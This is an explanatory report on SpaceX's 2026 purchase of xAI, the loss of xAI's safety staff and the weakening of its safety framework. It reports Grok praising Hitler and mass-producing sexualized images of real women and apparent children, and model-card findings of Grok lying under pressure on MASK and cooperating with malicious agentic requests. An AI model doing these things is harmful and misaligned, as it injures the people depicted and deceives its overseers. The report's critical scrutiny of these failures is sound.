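# SpaceX's 2026 acquisition of xAI and accountability for AI safety

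## What was xAI, and how did it become part of SpaceX?

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk and 11 researchers founded in March 2023. It makes Grok, a family of AI models and a chatbot of the same name, which people can use inside the social network X or separately. On February 2, 2026, Musk's rocket and satellite company, SpaceX, bought xAI in a deal that valued the two together at $1.25 trillion. SpaceX sold shares to the public four months later. xAI has since changed its name twice, to SpaceXAI in July 2026 and to SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, in October.

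The purchase matters for AI safety because xAI is one of the few developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Within a few months, xAI had a new owner and largely new leadership. All 11 of Musk's co-founders had left by the end of March.

### A benefit corporation, for a while

Musk had helped found OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as a nonprofit, and he left its board in 2018. When he announced xAI in July 2023, he presented it as the safer rival. He argued that a "politically correct" AI would be "incredibly dangerous", citing HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He said xAI's models would instead be "maximally truth-seeking". His argument for xAI's safety was more about honesty than about testing or outside oversight.

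xAI's legal form seemed to commit it more firmly to serving the public. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada as a benefit corporation (also called a public-benefit corporation), a for-profit company whose articles also commit it to a public purpose. The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* (2026) defines that purpose as a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Directors must consider how their decisions affect employees, customers, the community and the environment as well as shareholders. The company must also send shareholders an annual report on the good it has done.

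These duties are weaker than they sound. Directors do not have to put the public's interest ahead of anyone else's, they owe no duty to the people the company is supposed to benefit, and they pay no damages if it produces no public benefit. The statute requires only an outside standard for assessing the company. The company picks that standard, and its own board prepares the report. The Decoder wrote, incorrectly, that an outsider must assess the company every year. The strongest protection is probably the requirement that two-thirds of every class of shares agree before a company gives up the status or enters a merger that would end it.

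xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, so that rule did not apply to the two mergers that followed. Musk has since defended running xAI for profit, while conceding a cost. In his 2026 court case against OpenAI he testified that a founder "can go either way", and that the wrong lies in starting a nonprofit and then converting it, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders*. Under cross-examination he said that for-profit status "creates some safety risk" for an AI company. Asked whether xAI suffers from that risk, he answered "Yes", as Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* recorded.

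In the first merger, on March 28, 2025, xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, in an all-stock deal. Musk had owned X since October 2022. The deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting $12 billion of debt, and put both under a new parent, X.AI Holdings Corp. xAI took on X's debts and gained the platform on which Grok's answers and images reached the public.

### Grok's record before the sale

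Musk had complained that Grok's answers were too liberal, and on July 4, 2025, he announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". On July 8, after a further update, Grok's replies on X praised Adolf Hitler at length, referred to the chatbot as "MechaHitler" and included other antisemitic remarks. The US Department of Defense still announced a $200 million contract with xAI on July 14.

A larger scandal began that December, after Musk announced a feature that let X users edit any picture on the platform with Grok in one click. Users asked Grok's account to undress the women and children in real photographs, and it posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, traces the surge in images to December 31, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762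 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) gives the highest estimate of the harm. The group drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced on X between December 29 and January 8. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as photorealistic and sexualized. A further check, partly automated and partly by hand, found 101 that appeared to show children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, these counts imply roughly 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict minors.

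The total of 3 million depends heavily on the definition, which covered anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, along with sexual poses and imagery of sexual fluids. The researchers did not look at the prompts, so they could not tell how many of the people pictured had consented, or whether an original photograph was already sexualized. The figure for children is based on only 101 images, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Musk had also sued the Center in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was pending in January 2026.

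Other counts make it hard to dismiss the result as an opponent's exaggeration. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to analyze 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 41 percent of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. Their total is lower partly because they left out men and children and covered two fewer days. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined a separate set of more than 20,000 images. It found that 53 percent showed people in minimal attire, and that 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. Together, these figures suggest that about 43 percent of the images showed women in minimal attire, close to the newspaper's 41 percent.

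Around January 8, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. The following week it barred requests for images of real people in revealing clothing and declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and nonconsensual nudity. Users could still make sexual images in private on Grok's own app and website, which the limits did not cover. By then, governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations. SpaceX bought xAI 11 days after the Center and the newspaper published their estimates.

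### The terms

SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) is dated January 31, 2026, and the merger took effect on February 2. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. xAI shareholders received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share, and some xAI executives could choose cash instead, at $75.46 a share, according to the news site GDN Online.

An investor with 1,000 xAI shares, worth $75,460 at $75.46 each, would have received 143.3 SpaceX shares worth the same amount at about $527 each. Some coverage, including *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026), gives $526.59 as the price of an xAI share, but the arithmetic works only if that is the price of a SpaceX share. xAI accounted for $250 billion of the combined company's $1.25 trillion valuation, so its shareholders ended up with about a fifth of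 the company.

SpaceX split its stock five for one in May, which turned the investor's 143.3 shares into 716.5. SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) gave an expected offering price of $135 in June. At that price, the shares would have been worth about $96,700.

Musk was chief executive of both companies, so the price was not negotiated between independent parties. Investors had last valued SpaceX at $800 billion and xAI at $230 billion. At those valuations, xAI's shareholders would have received about 22 percent of the combined company, slightly more than they got. By that rough measure, the terms did not favor xAI, though the earlier valuations also came from private transactions, which outsiders had little chance to test.

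SpaceX and xAI merged while both were private, so Musk could set their relative values before either company had public shareholders who could object. The D&O Diary's *The SpaceX xAI Merger* (2026), a commentary on the liability of directors and officers, points out that a merger between listed companies would probably have drawn lawsuits over valuation, process and disclosure. Such a merger could also have invited comparison with an earlier deal in which Tesla, Musk's listed car company, bought SolarCity, a solar firm that his cousins founded and he chaired.

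### Why xAI stayed a separate company

SpaceX acquired xAI through a triangular merger, which kept xAI intact as a wholly owned subsidiary. In this kind of merger, the buyer sets up a shell company and merges it with the target, whose shareholders receive stock in the buyer. The target remains a separate company with its existing contracts and debts, and the buyer becomes its sole owner.

The main account of the reasons for the acquisition is Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026), which relies on unnamed people familiar with the transaction and on outside lawyers and analysts. One reason was that xAI's shareholders owe no tax on their SpaceX shares until they sell them.

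The deal's structure also addressed xAI's debt. xAI had inherited $12 billion in debt from X and borrowed at least $5 billion more, and lenders can often demand repayment when a borrower changes hands. The structure ensured that the purchase would not count as a change of control. This precaution may have been unnecessary, since one credit analyst thought the bond contracts already exempted a buyer affiliated with Musk.

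The remaining benefit was protection from lawsuits and regulators. If a court or an agency penalizes xAI or X over Grok's images, the penalty falls first on the subsidiary. Reuters described SpaceX as protected from any legal liability from xAI, but the lawyer it quoted, Gary Simon of Hughes Hubbard & Reed, made a narrower claim. He said that in such a deal "no prior liabilities of the target necessarily become liabilities of the parent", which leaves open what SpaceX might owe for its own conduct after it took control.

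The two companies are also less separate financially than legally. SpaceX owns all of xAI, so a fine or judgment that makes xAI less valuable also makes SpaceX less valuable. Bond investors plainly expected SpaceX to support xAI. xAI's five-year bonds traded at 107 cents on the dollar before news of the deal and at 113.5 two days after the announcement, although SpaceX had not taken on any obligation to repay them.

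SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) restates the group's results for every period to include both xAI and X, on the ground that Musk's companies were already under common control. A company files a Form S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. In February, lawyers had suggested that SpaceX might be able to leave xAI's accounts out of its public filings if xAI fell below a size threshold.

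### Data centers in space, or a lifeline

Musk's stated reason for the acquisition was electricity. "Global electricity demand for AI simply cannot be met with terrestrial solutions", he wrote on SpaceX's website. He proposed putting data centers into orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant. SpaceX has the rockets to launch them, and xAI needs the computing power. Musk estimated that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years. Gerut called the idea unproven and largely theoretical, and noted that Musk's post did not mention Grok.

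Skeptics focused instead on xAI's finances. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) contrasted SpaceX, which had lucrative government contracts and few credible competitors, with xAI, which faced heavy debts, well-funded rivals and regulatory scrutiny. Much of xAI's limited revenue came from Musk's other businesses. In 2025 it had $3.2 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $6.4 billion. In January 2026, Tesla disclosed a $2 billion investment in xAI.

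The two explanations are compatible, but the skeptics' has better evidence for now, because the losses and debts are on record while the orbital data centers are still a plan. Either way, xAI needed a great deal of capital, and SpaceX was about to raise it. The June offering of about 556 million shares at $135 would bring in about $75 billion. By then AI had also become central to SpaceX's pitch to investors, making up 93 percent of the $28.5 trillion market the company said it could address.

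### Later changes of name and structure

- **May 2026.** Musk announced that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company, and that Grok and X would become SpaceX's AI division.
- **June 12.** SpaceX listed on the Nasdaq exchange at a value of $1.77 trillion, in the largest initial public offering up to that time. Musk kept voting control.
- **July.** xAI became SpaceXAI.
- **August 14.** SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, for $60 billion in stock, and Cursor joined the SpaceXAI team.
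- **October.** President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" in place of "AI". On October 4 Musk agreed to a user's suggestion on X that SpaceXAI become SpaceXSI, and the new name was on the company's website by October 13.

The subsidiary still existed after the May announcement. In late October the terms of service named a separate legal entity, SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, a Nevada company based in Austin, Texas. The legal separation that SpaceX set up in February is presumably still in place.

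## Who left xAI, and what happened to its safety team?

xAI survived the merger as a legal entity, but the people inside it changed quickly. Four of Musk's 11 co-founders had left before SpaceX bought the company on February 2, 2026, and the other seven left within eight weeks of the sale. The leaders of xAI's safety work had mostly gone earlier, in December 2025, so the merger cannot explain their loss.

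### The co-founders' exits

*X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) covered the first six exits, and *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (The Next Web, 2026) covered the last two.

| Left | Co-founder | Reported reason or next step |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Kyle Kosic, who ran infrastructure | Went to OpenAI |
| February 2025 | Christian Szegedy, formerly of Google | — |
| August 2025 | Igor Babuschkin, chief engineer | Started a venture capital firm |
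| January 2026 | Greg Yang, formerly of Microsoft | Health |
| February 9 | Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team | "Next chapter" |
| February 10 | Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety | Tension over model performance |
| February 26 | Toby Pohlen, who led the Macrohard project | Time off |
| Week of March 9 | Zihang Dai | Weak coding tools |
| March 12 | Guodong Zhang, who led image generation | Took the blame for the coding product |
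| Late March | Manuel Kroiss, who led pretraining, the first stage of building a model | — |
| March 27 | Ross Nordeen, Musk's "right-hand operator" | — |

Press accounts differ on a few of these dates. *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) counts two exits in February, but there were three. Pohlen posted his farewell late on Thursday, February 26, according to *Elon Musk's xAI Loses Half Its Founders As Toby Pohlen Steps Down* (Sen, 2026). Zhang announced his exit on March 12. Musk wrote the same day that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up". The Next Web dates Musk's remark to March 13, but Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026), published on March 13, dates it to March 12.

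### Four product teams, then new managers

In the week that Wu and Ba left, Musk posted a recording of a 45-minute staff meeting at which he divided xAI into four teams. One would build the main Grok model and its voice features, another would build coding tools, and a third, Imagine, would handle images and video. The fourth, Macrohard, would attempt what Musk called "full digital emulation of entire companies". He said the reorganization had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". He also told staff that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones. At least 11 engineers said that week they were leaving, according to TechCrunch's *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?*.

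The new structure did not last. Pohlen left after leading Macrohard for only a few weeks, and xAI reportedly paused the project by mid-March. Musk then sent in "fixers" from SpaceX and Tesla, who audited xAI and dismissed several people whose work they judged inadequate, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Newswav's *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters*. Musk also recruited two people from Cursor, which SpaceX later bought, and apologized to talented applicants whom xAI had turned down.

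SpaceX managers took over in the spring. In April Michael Nicolls, a senior vice president at Starlink, SpaceX's satellite-internet service, became xAI's president. He told staff in a memo that the company was "clearly behind" its competitors, according to Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*. xAI's finance chief, Anthony Armstrong, left the same month (Wayt, *SpaceX and xAI*, 2026). In June Jack Garabedian, a Starlink engineer, took charge of the human data team, the hundreds of subject experts who help train Grok, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

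SpaceX made another round of cuts after xAI's name change in October. It laid off about 60 people, most of the team behind Grok's image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

### Why the co-founders left

Most of the evidence suggests that the co-founders left because of weak products and Musk's impatience. A week before Wu and Ba resigned, The Information reported that Musk was dissatisfied with Grok's progress. eWeek's *Elon Musk Rebuilding xAI Amid High Employee Turnover, Founder Departures* says that Musk complained at a staff meeting in March about xAI's coding tools, which trailed Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and that Dai and Zhang then resigned. The Financial Times reported that Musk had already relieved Zhang of his main duties. The Next Web wrote that every co-founder had "chosen to leave", which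 is too simple in at least Zhang's case.

Musk's later remarks fit this explanation. In August he told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind", according to *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026). Pearl relied on a report in The Information based on five anonymous insiders.

Employees also had financial and professional reasons to leave. The merger turned their xAI shares into SpaceX shares, which made it easier for them to fund their own projects. One engineer, Vahid Kazemi, wrote that "all AI labs are building the exact same thing, and it's boring", and said he was starting something new. Other former staff founded Nuraline, an AI infrastructure company. Competitors were paying researchers large sums, and Meta had reportedly offered some as much as $300 million over four years.

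None of this coverage links a co-founder's exit to safety. Even Ba, who was responsible for safety, publicly thanked Musk when he left and promised to stay close to the team. In his farewell message, he predicted that AI systems able to improve themselves would "likely go live" within 12 months, according to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026). Ba presented this as promising, though it is one of the developments that safety researchers worry about most.

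### What happened to the safety team

xAI's safety team was tiny well before the merger. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reported that the team had two or three people for most of 2025. Its job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with Grok. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people doing similar work.

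A small group of senior staff was responsible for product safety, AI safety and the model's behavior. Three of them announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving, about two months before the sale and just before Grok began posting large numbers of sexualized images on X.

The Post did not name the three. Intelligibberish's blog post *When AI Safety Teams Quit* identifies one as Norman Mu and says he led safety work on post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves) and reasoning. In a farewell message on X, Mu credited the safety team with xAI's first risk management framework, its first model cards and several rounds of safety training. He is much more likely to have left in December than in February 2026, the date some accounts give, because the blog's description matches the Post's on both timing and roles.

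The best-known allegations came out on February 13 in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026), a Verge article that quoted two anonymous former employees. The first, who had left earlier in 2026 and feared retaliation, said that xAI had let its safety team go. He said that little or no review of the models remained beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse imagery. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," he said, and he partly blamed the loss of the team for Grok's turn toward sexual content. He also said that xAI made many decisions about what to release in a company-wide group chat that included Musk.

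The second former employee had also left before the reorganization. He said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", and that Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because he equated safety with censorship. He also said that engineers put new work straight into the live product, and that for a long time no human reviewed it.

Neither man saw how xAI worked after the reorganization. The first man's own account mentions filters, so "zero safety" is an exaggeration. Neither account establishes whether the safety leaders quit or xAI pushed them out. The first man said xAI let the team go, while the Post reported only that three senior people had announced they were leaving.

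Even so, the core of their story is credible. The Post interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, obtained internal documents, and described the same neglect. Field also noticed that the organization chart Musk published in February showed no safety team, though this is weaker evidence because a chart of product teams could leave out a small group working across all of them. By early 2026, xAI probably had no safety team with the power to delay a release, but the evidence doesn't support the broader claim of "zero safety."

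xAI did start hiring again. After the image scandal it advertised new safety jobs, along with a post for a manager to handle requests from law enforcement. One of the safety jobs involved building software to detect abuse, spam and threats to children. That is useful work, but it is closer to content moderation than to testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The company's own page, xAI's *Trust & Safety*, says that it "actively" hires safety researchers and tests its models from the first stage of training through release. xAI does not appear to have publicly named a new head of safety since Ba left.

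### Musk's case against safety departments

Musk gave his fullest answer to the allegations on X, after the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz posted some of The Verge's quotations there. He said "everyone's job is safety" at xAI and contrasted this with "some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He also said that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety teams yet make the safest car and the safest rocket.

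Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reproduces Musk's reply in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* and points out how much it left unanswered. Musk did not say whether xAI's former safety team was also fake, or whether anyone at the company still worked mainly on safety. He also did not address the claim that engineers released their work without review.

Musk's examples do not support him well. According to Mowshowitz, Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team, and SpaceX has teams for flight safety and for mission assurance, which checks that a rocket and its payload will work. Musk's claim about the products themselves is better supported, at least for SpaceX, since NASA sends astronauts up in the company's Dragon capsule. The claim about Tesla is harder to judge. Mowshowitz disputes it, but only by asking four chatbots to name the safest car, of which three chose Mazda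 and one chose Volvo.

SpaceX has a reputation for reliable rockets, but its record on worker safety is much worse. In 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries at the company, including amputations, electrocutions and one death. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a later Reuters report, reports that some employees had blamed a lax safety culture and Musk's sense of urgency about reaching space. SpaceX did not comment on the findings at the time, but in court filings and elsewhere it has defended its record and said that it trains workers extensively in safety.

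The comparison with AI would be weak even if Musk were right about both companies. SpaceX needs a federal license to launch a rocket, and NASA certified Dragon before using it for regular astronaut flights. No US agency has to approve an AI model before its developer releases it. xAI's models therefore get less outside scrutiny than SpaceX's rockets, so an internal safety team matters more at xAI.

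The commercial incentives also differ. When a rocket explodes, SpaceX loses the rocket and perhaps the customer, so its engineers have a strong reason to prevent explosions. Grok harmed strangers by undressing them in photographs, yet the app grew more popular. Siddiqui and colleagues cite figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower showing that Grok's average daily downloads from January 1 to 19 were 72 percent higher than in the same period in December. xAI benefited in the short term, though investigations and lawsuits may eventually make such failures expensive for the company.

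Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could produce illegal sexual images, but they struggled to work out which team at xAI to contact, Siddiqui and colleagues reported. Unlike shared responsibility, a named safety team would at least have given them a clear contact.

Musk is right that a department without power can be just for show, and two or three people were unlikely to stop a release he wanted. But the obvious remedy is to give the team more authority. Mowshowitz points out that security and quality control are also everyone's job, yet companies still assign them to specialists.

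### Devin Kim's lawsuit

One former employee, the engineer Devin Kim, has made his allegations in court under his own name. He sued xAI and SpaceX on June 9, 2026, three days before SpaceX's shares began trading. His lawyers filed Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) in Santa Clara County, California. Its first claim is that both companies broke the state's whistleblower law by retaliating against him.

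Kim joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leadership post within months. He says he repeatedly warned that xAI was neglecting safety, particularly in Grok, with risks ranging from encouraging discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. By his account, xAI fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present his concerns to the company's leaders.

In the complaint, Kim blames Ba, his supervisor, and largely spares Musk. He says that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Ba ignored those instructions, rejected Kim's proposed safeguards and then fired him. According to AI Directory's summary of the complaint, Ba also tried to avoid tests connected with European Union rules when xAI released a model called Grok Code 1. If Kim is right, the co-founder responsible for safety obstructed it, and Ba's departure in February was a smaller loss to safety at xAI than it seemed.

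Kim's description of Musk seems to conflict with The Verge's, in which Musk treats safety as censorship. They could both be accurate if Musk wanted tests for weapons risks and compliance with the law but resisted limits on what Grok could say or draw. Kim also had a legal reason to stress Musk's instructions, because they make Ba's alleged conduct look like a breach of company policy as well as a disagreement about priorities.

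To win under the whistleblower law, Kim must show that he reported what he reasonably believed to be a violation of law, even if only to his superiors, and that his warnings contributed to his firing. Showing that Grok was dangerous isn't enough, which probably explains why the complaint says that xAI's neglect "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". If Kim meets both requirements, the companies can still win with clear and convincing evidence that they would have fired him anyway.

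The timing helps Kim's case if a safety presentation really was imminent. He has a stake in the outcome beyond the damages he seeks. In early June the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, announced that he would be its president.

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and neither appears to have answered the allegations publicly since. No ruling has been reported. SpaceX has an obvious defense available, since xAI fired Kim about five months before SpaceX bought it. It can argue that any liability belongs to xAI alone, which is the kind of separation that the merger's structure preserved.

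## What became of xAI's public safety commitments?

xAI has kept publishing safety documents since SpaceX bought it, and the newest ones cover more dangers than those from before the merger. But xAI has dropped the two numerical limits it had set for releasing a model. It did so six months after California began requiring large AI developers to follow their own published safety rules.

### A late framework with two limits

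xAI's main promise dates from May 2024, when it joined other leading developers at a summit in Seoul in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories agreed to disclose what their models could do, which uses were inappropriate and how they had assessed the risks, as Fortune (2025) recounted. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks in time for the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. A safety framework sets out which severe risks a developer tests for, what results would worry it and what it would then do.

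xAI met that deadline only on paper. The eight-page document that xAI (2025) published that day was a draft, and it applied only to future models "not currently in development". It therefore put no limits on any version of Grok that xAI had released or was already building. xAI promised an update within three months but took more than six. In the meantime it released Grok 4 without a safety report. The final framework came out on August 20, along with xAI's first model card, a document that reports how a developer tested a model.

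In the final framework, xAI (2025) divided severe risks into malicious use and loss of control, and set one limit for each. For malicious use, Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry in an internal test. For loss of control, it had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a public test in which researchers ask a model a question in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then ask for its view in a neutral setting. They count a lie when the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure.

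xAI called these limits its "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment", which implies that it would not release a model that failed. But it set out no procedure for a failed test, and it left room to release a model anyway if the expected benefits outweighed the risk. If it learned of an imminent disaster, it "may" cut off users, shut the system down or notify the police. It set no limit for cyberattacks, because outside tests had found its models less capable than a human professional. There it relied on training Grok to refuse criminal requests.

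The main objection to the second limit comes from AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, which says MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The objection is largely right, because a model could sabotage its developers' work, or hide its abilities from them, and still do well on MASK. Honesty matters somewhat for control, since a deceptive model is harder to supervise, but a limit of one-half is very loose. Grok 4 lied on 43 percent of the questions, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), and still passed.

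The biology and chemistry limit is closer to a real danger, but it measures an average, and a determined user can keep rewording a question. If Grok answered 1 attempt in 20, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and one answer is far from enough to build a weapon, but the limit is a poor measure of how well Grok resists a persistent user.

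### The framework before and after the merger

xAI (2025) first revised the framework on December 30, 2025, two days before the California law took effect and about a month before the merger. It kept both limits and stated that the framework complied with the law. It also adopted the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, where xAI's own had started at more than 100 deaths.

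The version that xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30, 2026, nearly five months after the merger, is a much bigger rewrite.

| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Malicious use; loss of control | Same | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Restricted biology and chemistry questions answered | Under 1 in 20 | Under 1 in 20 | No figure |
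| Lies on MASK | Under 1 in 2 | Under 1 in 2 | No figure, and MASK not named |
| Basis for release | Benefits may outweigh risks | Same, after a review of test results | Only if xAI judges the risks acceptable |
| Who is responsible | Unnamed "risk owners" | Unnamed "risk owners", who also carry out audits | Unnamed "risk owners" |
| Anonymous reports by staff that xAI is breaking the framework | Promised | Promised | Not mentioned |

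Parts of the new version are stronger. xAI now treats cyberattacks as a "core risk domain" and concedes that frontier models can already give attackers meaningful help. It promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and makes testing a condition of public release. It also dropped the clause that let it release a risky model for its benefits.

However, the new rule is harder for outsiders to check. Anyone could compare a Grok score with the old limits, but now xAI only has to decide that the risks are "acceptable", a term it does not define. The new framework mentions "risk tiers" and thresholds without specifying any. xAI may have set them in unpublished documents, since much of the framework's structure comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI gives no reason in the framework for removing the old limits.

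None of the three versions names a responsible person or even a job title. Now that xAI has also lost its senior safety staff, outsiders have no obvious person to ask whether the company is following its rules.

### Faster model cards with less about safety

xAI has become quicker to publish model cards. It had also published one for Grok 4.1 before the merger, as Handy AI's *Model Drop* notes.

| Model | Released | Card dated | Delay |
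|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | August 20, 2025 | About six weeks |
| Grok 4.20 | By April 7, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | Unclear, but the model was already public |
| Grok 4.5 | July 8, 2026 | July 14, 2026 | Six days |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | August 12, 2026 | None |

The Grok 4.20 card, published two months after the merger, is mostly about safety and refers to the framework. xAI reported that the model lied on 27 percent of MASK questions, down from 43 percent for Grok 4. But xAI also reported that when Grok 4.20 worked as an agent, carrying out tasks as well as answering questions, it complied with 30 percent of openly malicious requests in one test. In another test, xAI encouraged misuse through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, and Grok 4.20 cooperated 32 percent of the time, twice Grok 4's rate.

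xAI had also given outside testers an early version of Grok 4.20, to probe its refusals and look for deceptive or scheming behavior. The card has one notable gap. It gives no figure for the framework's biology and chemistry limit, only a statement that a filter refused "almost all" direct requests for restricted knowledge.

Three months later, the emphasis had shifted toward capabilities. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on July 8, and the model card followed six days later. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) describes its primary purpose as detailing the model's capabilities, and most of its early pages compare Grok with its competitors at coding, engineering and office work. The card still reports many safety tests, but it has no equivalent of the earlier audit for sabotage and cooperation with misuse, and it mentions no outside safety testers. xAI may have run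 such tests without reporting them.

The company also calls Grok 4.5's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry "sub-threshold" without giving the threshold. The model scored 65.5 percent on a test of practical virology, compared with 54 percent for Grok 4.20 and 22 percent for human experts.

The lying rate on MASK fell from 27 percent to 0.67 percent after xAI changed the scoring, so the two figures are not comparable. xAI no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The company now treats the result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

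xAI doesn't seem to have dropped its limits in order to release a model that would have failed them. With its safeguards on, Grok 4.5 refused 97.9 percent of dangerous biology queries and 96.7 percent of dangerous chemistry queries. That means it answered roughly 2 to 3 percent, below the old limit of 5 percent, though xAI may have used different questions. The loss matters more for later models, which could do worse without breaking any published limit.

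Grok 4.6 reached the European market on August 12, according to SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has the same date. The company disclosed in the card that it corrected several results five days later, including those for MASK, self-harm and hacking.

### The letter to SpaceX's investors

In May 2026, shortly before SpaceX sold shares to the public, four nonprofits warned its prospective investors about "unpriced risks" at xAI. WIRED reported that the lead group was Guidelight AI Standards, a new organization founded by two former OpenAI employees, the safety researcher Steven Adler and the policy adviser Page Hedley. The other three were Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, Encode AI and The Midas Project.

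The groups asked SpaceX to disclose whether xAI would continue developing frontier models. xAI's plans were unclear because SpaceX had just agreed to sell much of its computing capacity to Anthropic. If xAI did plan to continue, the groups wanted it to publish a safety and governance plan. They also asked whether it would adopt the practices "upon which its peers are converging", as quoted in Benzinga's *AI Safety Coalition Urges SpaceX Investors To Weigh xAI Risks*.

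They cited xAI's tiny safety staff, its lack of a detailed plan for cyberattacks, and Grok's public failures as evidence. At least 37 state attorneys general had written to xAI about the sexualized images. Hedley told WIRED that xAI's safety practices were the worst among frontier developers "nearly across the board", and that its incidents were "far out of proportion to its market share".

The groups conceded that xAI had made some recent improvements. They wrote that its record "has not, by itself, foreclosed a better future for the company". Neither SpaceX nor xAI immediately responded to WIRED, and SpaceX did not respond to Benzinga before publication. xAI's later actions addressed part of the letter. It released Grok 4.5 as a competitor to the leading models, and its June framework included a separate section on cyberattacks. Whether the letter influenced either decision is unknown.

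One improvement the groups credited was a wider agreement that lets the US government test xAI's models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, runs this kind of testing. The agreement gives people outside xAI a chance to find dangerous abilities early, which a model card published after release cannot do. But such agreements are voluntary and do not let CAISI block a release.

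xAI has also been unusually open about Grok's system prompts. It began publishing them in May 2025, after Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to its instructions. Publication lets outsiders see what xAI tells Grok to do, but it doesn't reveal how xAI trained the model or which filters it uses.

### From a D to an F

The most systematic outside assessment of xAI comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. About twice a year, it publishes an index in which a panel of experts grades AI companies. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), published two months before the merger, ranked xAI fourth of eight companies, with a D. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, ranked it seventh of nine, with an F.

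| Area | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Risk assessment | D | D- |
| Current harms | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | F |
| Information sharing | C | D |

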